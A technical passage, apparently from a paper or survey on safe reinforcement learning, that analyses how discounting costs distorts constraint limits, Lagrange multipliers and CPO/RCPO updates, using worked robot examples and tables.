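The episodic cost that a discounted limit allows also depends on episode length. If costs are spread evenly over the episode, the discounted limit of 10 in the original CPO experiments allows an episodic cost of about 27 in Ant-Circle but about 50 in Humanoid-Circle, whose episodes are twice as long.

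### Early and late costs

Imagine a robot that crosses open ground for the first half of a 1,000-step episode and then works among hazards, where it incurs 100 costs spread evenly over the last 500 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost is

$$0.2\sum_{t=500}^{999}0.99^t = 0.2\times 0.99^{500}\times\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{0.01} \approx 0.13.$$

The robot easily passes the converted limit of 2.5, although its episodic cost is four times the limit of 25.

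A second robot starts inside a hazard, needs ten steps to get out and then stays safe. Its discounted cost is $(1-0.99^{10})/0.01 \approx 9.6$, which exceeds the discounted limit, although its episodic cost is only 10.

No other discounted limit would classify both robots correctly, because rejecting the first requires a limit below 0.13 and accepting the second requires a limit of at least 9.6.

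The errors can be much larger. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot that is safe for the first 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 stays within the limit of 2.5. A robot that is unsafe only for the first three steps exceeds the limit, with a discounted cost of 2.97.

The walking tasks of Kim and colleagues show how this could happen. Episodes last 500 steps, and a robot that falls stays frozen on the ground until the end. One cost is 1 at each step where the body is too low, and its discounted sum is limited to 2.5. If the discounting is counted from the start of the episode, a robot could fall at step 344 every time, lie there for the other 156 steps, and still meet the limit. Its body would be too low for 31% of steps, when the intended rate is 2.5%.

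The conversion works well when costs are spread evenly over the episode. In three of the four Safety Gym tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, the version of their algorithm that constrains mean cost ended with an undiscounted cost rate close to the intended 0.025. These tasks give the robot a new target whenever it reaches the old one, so it probably faces similar risks throughout.

Variable episode lengths cause a further problem. As Tetteh and Fleming define it, an episode ends at the time limit or when the environment terminates it, whichever comes first. If a robot incurs 25 costs spread evenly over 200 steps and the episode then ends, its episodic cost is at the limit, but its discounted cost is 10.8, more than four times the limit converted for 1,000 steps.

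### What a discounted limit can guarantee

Costs are never negative in these tasks, and every discount weight lies between $\gamma^{T-1}$ and 1. It follows that

$$\gamma^{T-1}J_{\text{ep}} \;\le\; J_\gamma \;\le\; J_{\text{ep}}.$$

The right-hand inequality means that every policy that meets the episodic limit also meets an unconverted discounted limit of 25. The problem is that many policies that exceed the episodic limit also meet the discounted limit.

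The left-hand inequality guarantees that $J_{\text{ep}} \le d$ if $J_\gamma \le d\,\gamma^{T-1}$, regardless of when the costs occur. For $d = 25$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this limit on $J_\gamma$ is about 0.0011. A policy with evenly spread costs could then take only one unsafe step in about 92 episodes, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Using the fact that each step has a cost of at most 1 raises the limit only to 0.0012.

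A related result has the same weakness. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a discounted constraint to keep the probability of being unsafe below a chosen $\delta$ up to time $T$. It assumes that some policy has an unsafe probability of at most $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\delta$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 999$, this limit is about 2 in 100 million.

A discounted constraint can enforce an undiscounted limit much more easily when episodes are short. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) proves that a discounted constraint can be a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of any violation if $\gamma$ is high enough and the horizon is short enough. In a treatment with 24 decisions and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the last decision has a weight of 0.79, so lowering the discounted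 limit by about a fifth would guarantee that the policy meets the original limit without discounting.

### Higher discount factors

Raising $\gamma$ brings the two criteria closer together. The table uses an episodic limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. The rows on unsafe steps assume that each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and that behaviour is the same in every episode.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
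|---|---|---|---|
| Converted limit | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Steady episodic cost allowed by an unconverted 25 | 250 | 126 | 40 |
| Discounted cost of 100 late costs | 0.13, passes | 3.0, passes | 47.7, fails |
| Discounted cost of 10 early costs | 9.6, fails | 9.8, fails | 10.0, passes |
| Most unsafe steps that can pass the converted limit | 633 | 310 | 42 |
| Fewest unsafe steps that can fail it | 3 | 6 | 16 |
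| Discounted limit that guarantees 25 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 9.2 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, the converted limit classifies both example robots correctly. The guaranteed limit also becomes usable, since it allows a policy with evenly spread costs to have an episodic cost of up to about 14.6. But dividing the cost rate by $1-\gamma$ no longer works as a shortcut, because $\gamma^T$ is now 0.37 instead of nearly zero. The shortcut gives a limit of 25, the same as the original episodic limit, when the correct conversion is 15.8.

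$\gamma$ has to be about 0.9999 for the last of 1,000 steps to keep at least 90% of its weight. A discounted limit of 22.5 would then guarantee an episodic cost of at most 25. However, such a high discount factor makes the sampled costs noisier.

### Measuring discounted cost from later states

The late-cost robot passes because the constraint applies only to the discounted cost from the start of the episode. From step 500 onwards, its discounted cost is about 20, so it would exceed a limit of 2.5 applied there.

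Ma and colleagues apply their limit in this way. They require the discounted future cost to stay under the limit from every state where that is possible, and they train on states from the whole episode. A limit on every step gives a far better guarantee than a limit on the first one. Let $v_t$ be the expected discounted cost from step $t$ onwards, so that $\bar c_t = v_t - \gamma v_{t+1}$ and $v_T = 0$. Adding up these costs gives

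$$J_{\text{ep}} = v_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}v_t.$$

If no $v_t$ exceeds 2.5, the episodic cost is at most $2.5 \times (1 + 0.01\times 999) \approx 27.5$. Lowering the limit on $v_t$ to 2.27 guarantees an episodic cost of at most 25. This prevents policies from exceeding 25 through late costs, but it still rules out the robot that needs ten steps to leave a hazard.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, with a limit of 10% unsafe steps, their method was safer than TRPO-Lagrangian but earned less reward.

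| Task | Method | Unsafe steps | Test episodes over 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Ma and colleagues | 6.4% | 3 of 100 | 17.1 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 of 100 | 18.8 |
| Car-Goal | Ma and colleagues | 6.1% | 8 of 100 | 7.5 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.3% | 69 of 100 | 12.5 |

The methods also differ in how they learn, so the table does not isolate the effect of the stricter constraint.

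A milder option is to average the discounted future cost over all the states in an episode. Lim and Yoo do this in one of their two cost estimates. A cost at step $t$ then counts towards the value of that state and every earlier one, which gives it a total weight of

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k = \frac{1-\gamma^{t+1}}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the weight is 0.001 at the first step and close to 0.1 from about step 400 onwards. With the converted limit of 2.5, both example robots are now classified correctly. The robot with 100 late costs has a weighted total of 10 and fails, while the robot with ten early costs has a weighted total of 0.05 and passes. Most of the remaining error concerns early costs, since a robot that is unsafe for the first 79 steps and safe afterwards would still pass.

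### A limit of zero

If the limit is zero, costs are non-negative and $\gamma > 0$, the discounted and undiscounted constraints allow exactly the same policies over a finite horizon. Either sum is zero only if every $\bar c_t$ is zero, which means that the policy incurs no cost at any step with probability 1.

Wagner and colleagues rely on this in SB-TRPO, where they express their ban on unsafe events as a discounted cost of exactly zero so that they can use standard methods for constrained problems. They consider positive limits suitable only for soft constraints, such as limits on wear or resource use.

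The equivalence holds only when the cost is exactly zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is unsafe at each of the last 20 steps of every 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of just under 0.001. A designer who treats this cost as zero would miss the unsafe steps.

Problems in which an agent must reach a goal safely have a similar property. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a value of $\beta^N$ to a policy that arrives safely after $N$ steps, where $\beta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a value of zero to a policy that never arrives safely. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the value is positive exactly when the policy arrives safely, and discounting only adds a preference for arriving sooner.

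When outcomes are random, discounting can give a riskier policy a higher score than a slower, certain one. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving with certainty after 100 steps has a value of 0.37, while a 50% chance of arriving after ten steps has a value of 0.45.

Discounting lowers the estimated probability of success, so a requirement for a minimum probability becomes stricter. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a compensation factor to bring discounted estimates of the probability of safe arrival closer to the true values, which makes them much less conservative. Discounting costs without converting the limit loosens the constraint, because it understates harm.

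### When to discount costs

Discounted cost is the right quantity to constrain if the process has the same chance of ending after every step, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that chance is 1%, and only about one run in 23,000 would last 1,000 steps. This argument does not apply to Safety Gym's fixed-length episodes. If the chance of ending depends on the agent's behaviour, as when a robot falls over, the designer should model the ending directly instead of using a constant discount factor.

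Discounting also makes sense if later harm matters less. A repair bill is cheaper next year than today because the money can earn interest until then. But with one decision a day, an interest rate of 5% a year gives a discount factor of about 0.99987, which is far weaker discounting than $\gamma = 0.99$. A cost after 1,000 days still keeps about seven eighths of its weight. For injuries, it is hard to see why later ones should matter less.

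For resource use, Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. The example justifies a positive limit but not discounting, because the battery's capacity limits the undiscounted total, and a unit of charge used late drains the battery as much as one used early.

Designers often discount cost for convenience. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of limits on expected total cost to their close fit with the value function for reward. Researchers have studied the theory of such problems and developed algorithms with guarantees. The survey uses a separate discount factor for cost, so a designer can discount cost less heavily than reward. In tasks that never end, designers can instead limit average cost, which does not give early steps more weight.

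A designer can discount reward without discounting cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises discounted reward under a limit on undiscounted cost, and Li and colleagues state their problem in the same way. This preserves the meaning of the safety limit but encourages the agent to take risks early. For example, if a shortcut is available at every step, and each use earns one extra unit of reward at a cost of 1, then under a limit of 25 the best policy takes the shortcut at the first 25 steps, because the same reward at step 500 would be worth less than 1% as much. If reward were also undiscounted, the agent would have no reason to prefer early shortcuts to late ones.

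## Discounted cost gradients with an undiscounted limit

Many constrained algorithms update the multiplier ν from undiscounted episodic cost but update the policy with discounted cost advantages.

Ji and colleagues use this mixture in at least one algorithm, and Tetteh and Fleming also combine an undiscounted limit with discounted value functions. Li and colleagues include the mixture in their problem statement, where the constraint is undiscounted and the critic that compares actions is discounted. General-purpose software has a similar mismatch. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, list seven codebases, including OpenAI Baselines and RLlib, that discount the critic but not the policy update. Researchers usually judge the resulting policies by their undiscounted reward.

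### Less noise, more bias

Suppose the costs at different steps are independent and have the same variance. With $n$ steps left, the undiscounted sum of future costs has $n$ times the variance of a single cost. Discounting replaces $n$ with

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{2k} = \frac{1-\gamma^{2n}}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 50 at the first of 1,000 steps, a twentyfold reduction. The reduction is smaller at later steps because fewer costs remain. The variance of the remaining sum, averaged over the episode, falls about tenfold.

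The toy problem is a best case for discounting. With an exact baseline, discounting the cost-to-go reduces the variance due to other steps from 297 to 28 and the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from 17.9 to 7.1. The mean stays at 24.4 because each risky action incurs its cost immediately, before any discount applies.

Discounting also removes part of the signal when costs arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 200 steps after the action that caused it keeps 13% of its weight. The table shows how the two effects change with γ over 1,000 steps.

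| γ | Average variance of remaining cost, undiscounted = 1 | Weight after 20 steps | Weight after 200 steps | Weight after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A better critic cannot remove this bias, because even an exact discounted critic gives late costs too little weight.

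Discounting can help for reasons other than reducing noise. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting, and measured undiscounted reward. The best discount factor for the critic was always below 1, even when they trained the critic on one-step targets, which are much less noisy than full sampled returns. They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions to reduce the noise further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the extra data mostly did no harm, but with $\gamma = 1$ performance dropped significantly on four of the six robots.

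Their explanation is that long-range predictions are harder for a network to represent. To test it, they replaced discounting with critics that predict undiscounted reward over a fixed number of future steps. Shorter horizons usually worked better when the network learned only horizons up to the one in use. When it learned every horizon up to 1,024 steps, regardless of which one was in use, the longest was almost always among the best. An agent with an undiscounted critic may therefore need a different training method as well as more data. These experiments used only rewards and did not test whether rare binary costs create the same difficulty.

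### How quickly the process forgets

The classical analysis of this trade-off is *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; first published in 2001). It concerns the average reward of a process that never ends, and the argument applies equally to average cost.

Let $\rho$ be the vector of long-run state frequencies under the policy, $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities between states, $c$ the vector of costs in each state, and $V$ the vector of discounted cost values. The average cost is $\rho^{\top}c$, and the values satisfy $V = c + \gamma PV$. The gradient of the average cost is therefore

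$$\nabla(\rho^{\top}c) = (\nabla\rho)^{\top}(V - \gamma PV).$$

The long-run frequencies also satisfy $\rho^{\top}P = \rho^{\top}$. Differentiating this gives $(\nabla\rho)^{\top}P = (\nabla\rho)^{\top} - \rho^{\top}\nabla P$, and substituting it above gives

$$\nabla(\rho^{\top}c) = (1-\gamma)(\nabla\rho)^{\top}V + \gamma\,\rho^{\top}(\nabla P)V.$$

Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, GPOMDP, estimates $\rho^{\top}(\nabla P)V$ from a single run by multiplying scores by discounted future costs. It ignores the term containing $\nabla\rho$, which describes how the long-run state frequencies change with the policy.

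The ignored term vanishes as γ approaches 1, although $V$ itself grows without limit. The growing part of $V$ is the same in every state, and it cancels because changes in frequencies add up to zero. What remains depends on how much the current state still affects the distant future. Baxter and Bartlett prove that, if the transition matrix has distinct eigenvalues, the relative error along the true gradient is at most a constant times

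$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. The influence of the starting state fades roughly as $\xi^t$, so $1/(1-\xi)$ measures how long the process remembers it. This is its mixing time. Discounting does little harm if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is much longer than the mixing time.

For a process with two states and a positive second eigenvalue, the expression is exactly the share of the gradient lost to discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is 9% for a memory of 10 steps, 50% for 100 steps and 91% for 1,000 steps. The gradient's direction is still correct because all its components shrink by the same factor. In larger problems where some effects fade quickly and others slowly, the direction becomes wrong because the components shrink by different factors. For example, if one policy parameter affects only the fast part of the process and another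 affects only the slow part, their gradients can shrink by 9% and 91% respectively.

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, tested GPOMDP on a three-state problem, small enough that the true gradient could be calculated. Even with $\gamma = 0$, the estimated direction became indistinguishable from the true one, and the relative error was only 7.7%. States and actions stop affecting this process almost immediately, since the chance of moving to the rewarded state depends only on the latest action.

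A robot that falls and cannot get up is at the other extreme. In the walking tasks of Kim and colleagues, a fall at the start of a 500-step episode can lead to almost 500 unsafe steps, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted sum is about 99. Discounting therefore counts only about a fifth of the unsafe steps caused by the action that led to the fall, whereas it counts almost all of those caused by a stumble from which the robot recovers in five steps.

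Baxter and Bartlett state that the variance grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$, while Baxter and colleagues give $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Both rates can occur in a long version of the toy problem. With an exact baseline, only chance variations in future costs remain, and their variance grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without a baseline, each score also multiplies the expected future cost of $p/(1-\gamma)$, whose square gives the faster rate. Raising the discount factor therefore increases the variance much less with a good baseline.

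### The missing factor γ^t

The policy gradient theorem for discounted cost contains two discounts. One is inside $Q_C$, where it reduces the weight of costs that come long after an action. The other is a factor $\gamma^t$ in front of the score, which reduces the weight of actions taken late in the episode. Most software keeps the discount inside $Q_C$ and drops the factor in front, giving the update

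$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_C^{\gamma}(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the superscript marks a discounted action value. All eight algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, do this, according to Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms pointed it out.

Dropping $\gamma^t$ is an error if the goal is to control discounted cost. The gradient of undiscounted cost does not contain this factor, so for a limit on total episode cost, the only error is the discount inside $Q_C$. Zhang and colleagues take this view, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the usual update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient.

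In the toy problem, restoring $\gamma^t$ would make the estimate worse. The table assumes an exact baseline and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Estimate from one episode | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 24.4 | 17.9 | 73% |
| Discounted future costs, no $\gamma^t$ | 24.4 | 7.1 | 29% |
| Discounted future costs, with $\gamma^t$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 66% |

With $\gamma^t$, the estimate uses little more than the first few hundred steps of each episode and wastes the rest of the data.

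The usual update still has a strange property. Nota and Thomas prove that it is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Their example has two decisions, which we can translate into the corridor problem used earlier. A robot enters a corridor with probability $p_1$ and, once inside, takes a risky action with probability $p_2$, at a cost of 1. Each probability has its own logit, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The expected undiscounted cost is $p_1p_2$, and the usual update has the components

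$$F_1 = \gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

If $F$ were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Instead, they differ by

$$\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1} - \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2} = (1-\gamma)\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2),$$

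which is positive whenever $\gamma < 1$. The cause is easy to see. Entering the corridor and acting inside it are jointly responsible for the same cost, but the update discounts that cost only for the decision to enter. With one step between the decisions, a discount of 0.99 hardly matters. With 200 steps between them, the decision to enter gets 13% of its proper weight.

Following a direction that is not a gradient can still lead to a good policy, so Nota and Thomas also built an example in which it leads to the worst one. A single parameter controls the same choice in every state, and $\gamma = 0$. In the starting state, option A earns 1 and option B loses 1. In the next state, A loses 2 and then earns 100, while B earns 2 and then loses 100. Always choosing A is best both with and without discounting. But the update counts only immediate rewards, and B's advantage of 4 in the second state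 outweighs A's advantage of 2 in the first. The policy therefore moves steadily towards always choosing B. Either restoring $\gamma^t$ or removing the discount from the action values would prevent this. Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for $\gamma \geq 0.99$ if the horizon is long.

A revision from October 2026 clarifies that the theorem applies to the plain expected update. Trust-region methods and PPO follow gradients of surrogates computed from a fixed batch, and the theorem does not rule those out. In one-step tasks, the usual update is an ordinary gradient.

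Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest why software developers have had little reason to restore the factor $\gamma^t$. They compared PPO with a version that includes $\gamma^t$ in 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in eight of them, even when measured by discounted reward. The late steps seem to help the network learn useful features. When they reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, the late steps became misleading, and the version with $\gamma^t$ did much better in 10 of the 12 combinations. With an undiscounted limit, however, late steps are part of the objective even when they differ from the early ones.

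Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, calculate how much dropping $\gamma^t$ can matter. Let $\rho_\gamma$ be the distribution of states with discounted weights, and $\rho_1$ the distribution with equal weight on every step. If, under every policy, the episode is still running after $m$ steps with probability at most $q$, then

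$$\lVert\rho_\gamma-\rho_1\rVert_1 \le \frac{2m}{1-q}(1-\gamma).$$

The resulting error in the normalised gradient also shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, but its constant grows with $m^2$. The bounds are loose for long episodes. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, $m$ is 1,000 and $q$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the distance between the distributions is then 20, although the distance cannot exceed 2. If the state includes the time step, the actual distance is about 1.34.

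Wang and colleagues measure the error of the usual update relative to the gradient of discounted cost or reward. Their bounds therefore show that the update approaches the discounted gradient as γ approaches 1, but they do not measure its distance from the undiscounted gradient.

Another of their results is more relevant to constrained training. If a policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, and every state can be a starting state, the usual update still reaches the best policy for the discounted objective. The missing factor changes the weight of each state, but not which action is best there. For a fixed ν, such a policy ends up choosing the actions that maximise the discounted total of reward minus ν times cost.

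### What the multiplier can repair

Suppose training settles with ν above zero. The multiplier has stopped drifting, so the average episodic cost must equal the limit. This holds even though the policy learns from discounted advantages, because the multiplier uses the recorded costs. Let $\tilde b$ be the discounted cost direction. The policy stops changing when

$$g = \nu\,\tilde b,$$

whereas the best policy under an undiscounted limit satisfies $g = \nu b$. If every cost arrived exactly 200 steps after its action, $\tilde b$ would equal $0.13\,b$. The multiplier would rise to about 7.5 times its proper value, and the policy would be the same as with undiscounted advantages. The multiplier can correct the length of the cost gradient in this way, but it cannot correct the direction.

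The direction is wrong when costs arrive after different delays. Suppose a robot faces 50 independent choices in each episode, and taking the risky option in any of them incurs a cost of 1. In 25 of the choices, the cost is immediate, and avoiding it means giving up 1 unit of reward. In the other 25, the cost comes 200 steps later, and avoiding it means giving up 0.5 units. In both cases, the robot loses the reward at the moment of choice.

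It is sensible to avert the delayed costs first, because averting one gives up only half as much reward as averting an immediate cost. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a delayed cost counts as only 0.134 in the cost advantage. The robot therefore averts it only when $0.134\,\nu$ exceeds 0.5, which requires a multiplier $\nu$ of about 3.7, whereas it averts an immediate cost as soon as $\nu$ exceeds 1. As a result, the discounted policy averts the immediate costs first, even though each one takes twice as much reward to avert.

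| Limit | Least reward the robot must forgo | Reward forgone with discounted advantages | Correct ν | ν with discounted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | At least 1 | At least 3.7 |

The robot meets every limit, so its episodic cost doesn't reveal the problem. At limits of 40 and 25, it gives up twice as much reward as necessary. At a limit of zero, it gives up no extra reward, because it has to avert every cost anyway. A designer also can't read ν as the reward lost by averting one more cost. At a limit of 40, this reading gives a full unit of reward, but the true figure is 0.5.

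The distortion would be smaller if the lost reward were also delayed. With the same γ for reward and cost, a reward lost 200 steps later shrinks by the same factor as a cost averted 200 steps later, so the comparison between them stays correct. The distortion is greatest when rewards are immediate and harm comes later, as when a shortcut saves time now but leaves the robot surrounded by hazards.

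If costs come very long after the actions that cause them, ν may not settle within a training run. A cost 900 steps after its action has a weight of about 0.0001, so ν would have to be roughly 8,500 times its proper value to compensate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an excess cost of 10, ν rises by only 33 over the 333 updates of a Safety Gym run. The policy exceeds the cost limit throughout, and the growing ν makes it needlessly cautious about immediate costs.

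In the worst case, a higher multiplier ν makes the policy less safe. Suppose that avoiding a cost of 1 now leads to three costs of 1 about 200 steps later. The episodic cost rises by 2. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the later costs together count as 0.4, so the discounted advantage indicates a reduction of 0.6. As ν rises, the policy postpones more costs and exceeds the limit by more, which raises ν further. At $\gamma = 0.995$ the three later costs together count as 1.1, just enough to give the advantage the right sign.

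This makes it hard to tell from the final cost alone why a policy exceeded the limit. Tetteh and Fleming found that three algorithms with nearly the same return on PointGoal1 had average costs between 47 and 52, against a limit of 25. Discounting by itself would not explain a violation if the multiplier had settled above zero and the test conditions matched training. The multiplier may not have settled, the deterministic test policy may have behaved differently, or postponed costs may have distorted the gradient. However, Li and colleagues report average final costs within the limit on all seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks they tested, so a discounted cost critic does not always cause violations.

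### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) chose the mixture deliberately in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* and stated when it is safe. They wanted to handle constraints on averages and failure probabilities as well as discounted sums. A bootstrapping critic needs a quantity whose value in one state can be computed from its value in the next, and many constraints lack this form. Their algorithm, RCPO, therefore trains the critic with a discounted penalty as a guide and uses the original constraint only to update the multiplier.

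RCPO has three parts that learn at different speeds:

1. The critic learns fastest. It predicts the discounted sum of the penalised reward, $r_t - \nu c_t$.
2. The policy learns more slowly and follows the critic's predictions.
3. The multiplier learns slowest. It rises or falls according to the sampled value of the real constraint, without a critic.

The differences in speed let the proof treat ν as fixed while the policy learns, and both ν and the policy as fixed while the critic learns.

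Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the real constraint if every local minimum of the discounted penalty also meets it. If the policy breaks the real constraint, ν keeps rising until the penalty dominates the reward. The policy then moves towards a local minimum of the discounted penalty, which by assumption meets the real constraint.

Their example is a robot with a limit on average motor torque. A policy that applies no torque minimises both the discounted penalty and the average torque, so reducing the discounted penalty moves the policy towards meeting the limit. A navigation task could satisfy the same condition if the robot can always reduce its cost to zero by staying away from hazards, and if gradient descent does not get stuck before reaching such a policy.

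The postponed costs above show how the assumption can fail. Suppose a robot makes 25 choices between a cost of 1 now and three costs of 1 about 200 steps later, and the limit is 25. Accepting all the immediate costs meets the limit exactly. Postponing all of them minimises the discounted penalty but gives an episodic cost of 75. This local minimum is unsafe, so the proof no longer applies.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the discounted gradient may be unreliable in such cases. They suggest estimating the gradient of the real constraint from complete episodes instead, which loses the critic's lower variance. Even when the assumption holds, it guarantees only that the final policy meets the constraint. The robot with 50 choices satisfies the assumption, because averting every cost minimises both sums, but it can still give up twice as much reward as necessary.

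The experiments mostly lack delayed costs. On six simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues limited average torque to 25% and used $\gamma = 0.99$. The final averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, with three slightly over the limit. The penalty at each step is the torque the agent has just chosen, so discounting hardly changes which action the cost is attributed to. In a grid world with a limit on the probability of crashing, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that used complete sampled episodes. This result supports the claim that a discounted critic reduces noise, but testing the bias would require actions whose harm appears hundreds of steps later.

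### Mixed units in CPO

Trust-region methods have a further problem, because they add a measured cost to a predicted change in cost. Both must be in the same units. In the discounted problem of Achiam and colleagues, the condition on a new policy is

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d,$$

where the expectation is over the states that the current policy visits, with discounted weights, and the actions that the new policy would take. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of all the discount weights. It turns an average per step into a discounted total, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 100.

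An undiscounted total over 1,000 steps requires a factor of 1,000 instead. Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding bound for undiscounted returns, in which the state weights sum to the expected episode length. If an implementation measures $J_C(\pi_k)$ and $d$ as episodic costs but keeps the factor of 100, it underestimates every change in cost by a factor of ten, even when costs are immediate.

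Suppose the current policy has an episodic cost of 20 and the limit is 25. The formula converts the allowed increase of 5 into an average advantage of 0.05 per step. Over 1,000 steps, that would raise the episodic cost by 50, to 70.

Above the limit, the same mistake makes the algorithm too strict. At an episodic cost of 35, the policy has to reduce its cost by 0.01 per step, but the formula requires a reduction of 0.1. This is impossible because the policy incurs only 0.035 per step. CPO would then take a recovery step and ignore reward. With immediate costs, any measured cost above about 27.8 would trigger a recovery step, since even a policy with no cost would fail the mistaken test. The trust region limits the size of each update, but the policy could still alternate between increasing cost too freely and ignoring reward. The line search would not prevent this if it used the same wrong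 factor.

An implementation can make the units consistent in two ways. It can keep episodic costs and multiply the average advantage by the average episode length or, equivalently, divide the excess cost, $J_C(\pi_k) - d$, by that length. It can also measure the current cost with discounting and convert the limit to match, but this constrains a different quantity. Code that compares undiscounted cost with the limit, as Lim and Yoo's appears to do, needs the factor of 1,000, and the final cost alone isn't enough to determine whether the code includes that factor.

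Correct units do not restore the guarantee for large policy updates. The bound Zhang and colleagues derive includes a penalty for the difference between the old and new policies. This penalty grows with the square of the episode length, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the discounted bound. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 1,000,000 and 10,000. With advantages of the same size, a guarantee on episodic cost would therefore require a KL divergence about 100 times smaller.

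The factor of 1,000 also corrects only the costs that arrive soon after an action. If the advantages are discounted, a cost 200 steps later is still weighted by 0.13, so CPO underestimates the resulting change in episodic cost by a factor of 7.5. Unlike a Lagrangian method, CPO cannot build up a correction over many updates, because it calculates a new multiplier from each batch using the same discounted advantages.

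## Methods that constrain undiscounted cost

If discounted advantages give late costs too little weight, one remedy is to set γ to 1, but the usual guarantees for trust-region methods depend on discounting. The usual critic also depends on it, because its predictions would otherwise grow without limit in a task that never ends. An algorithm can avoid both problems by constraining the average cost per step, or by using the fact that an episode ends.

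### Why the standard guarantee needs discounting

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe a policy can become in one exact CPO update. If δ bounds the KL divergence, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ is about 5,600. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the bound permits a discounted cost some 560 above the limit. But with costs of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would take a value of δ at least several hundred times smaller, and 300,000 times smaller if $\epsilon_C$ stayed at 0.1.

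One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts a per-step average into a discounted total. The other accounts for the new policy visiting different states. The proof uses no information about the environment, so the bound must cover the case where these differences build up over the whole effective horizon.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) shows that multiplying a discounted total by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an amount per step, which approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1. This cancels one of the two factors in the bound, but the other still grows without limit.

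### Costs above and below the average

Over an infinite horizon, the undiscounted sum of costs is usually infinite. Subtracting the average cost from each step gives a finite quantity, the differential value function:

$$\bar V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(c_t - J_C(\pi)\bigr)\,\middle|\,s_0 = s\right].$$

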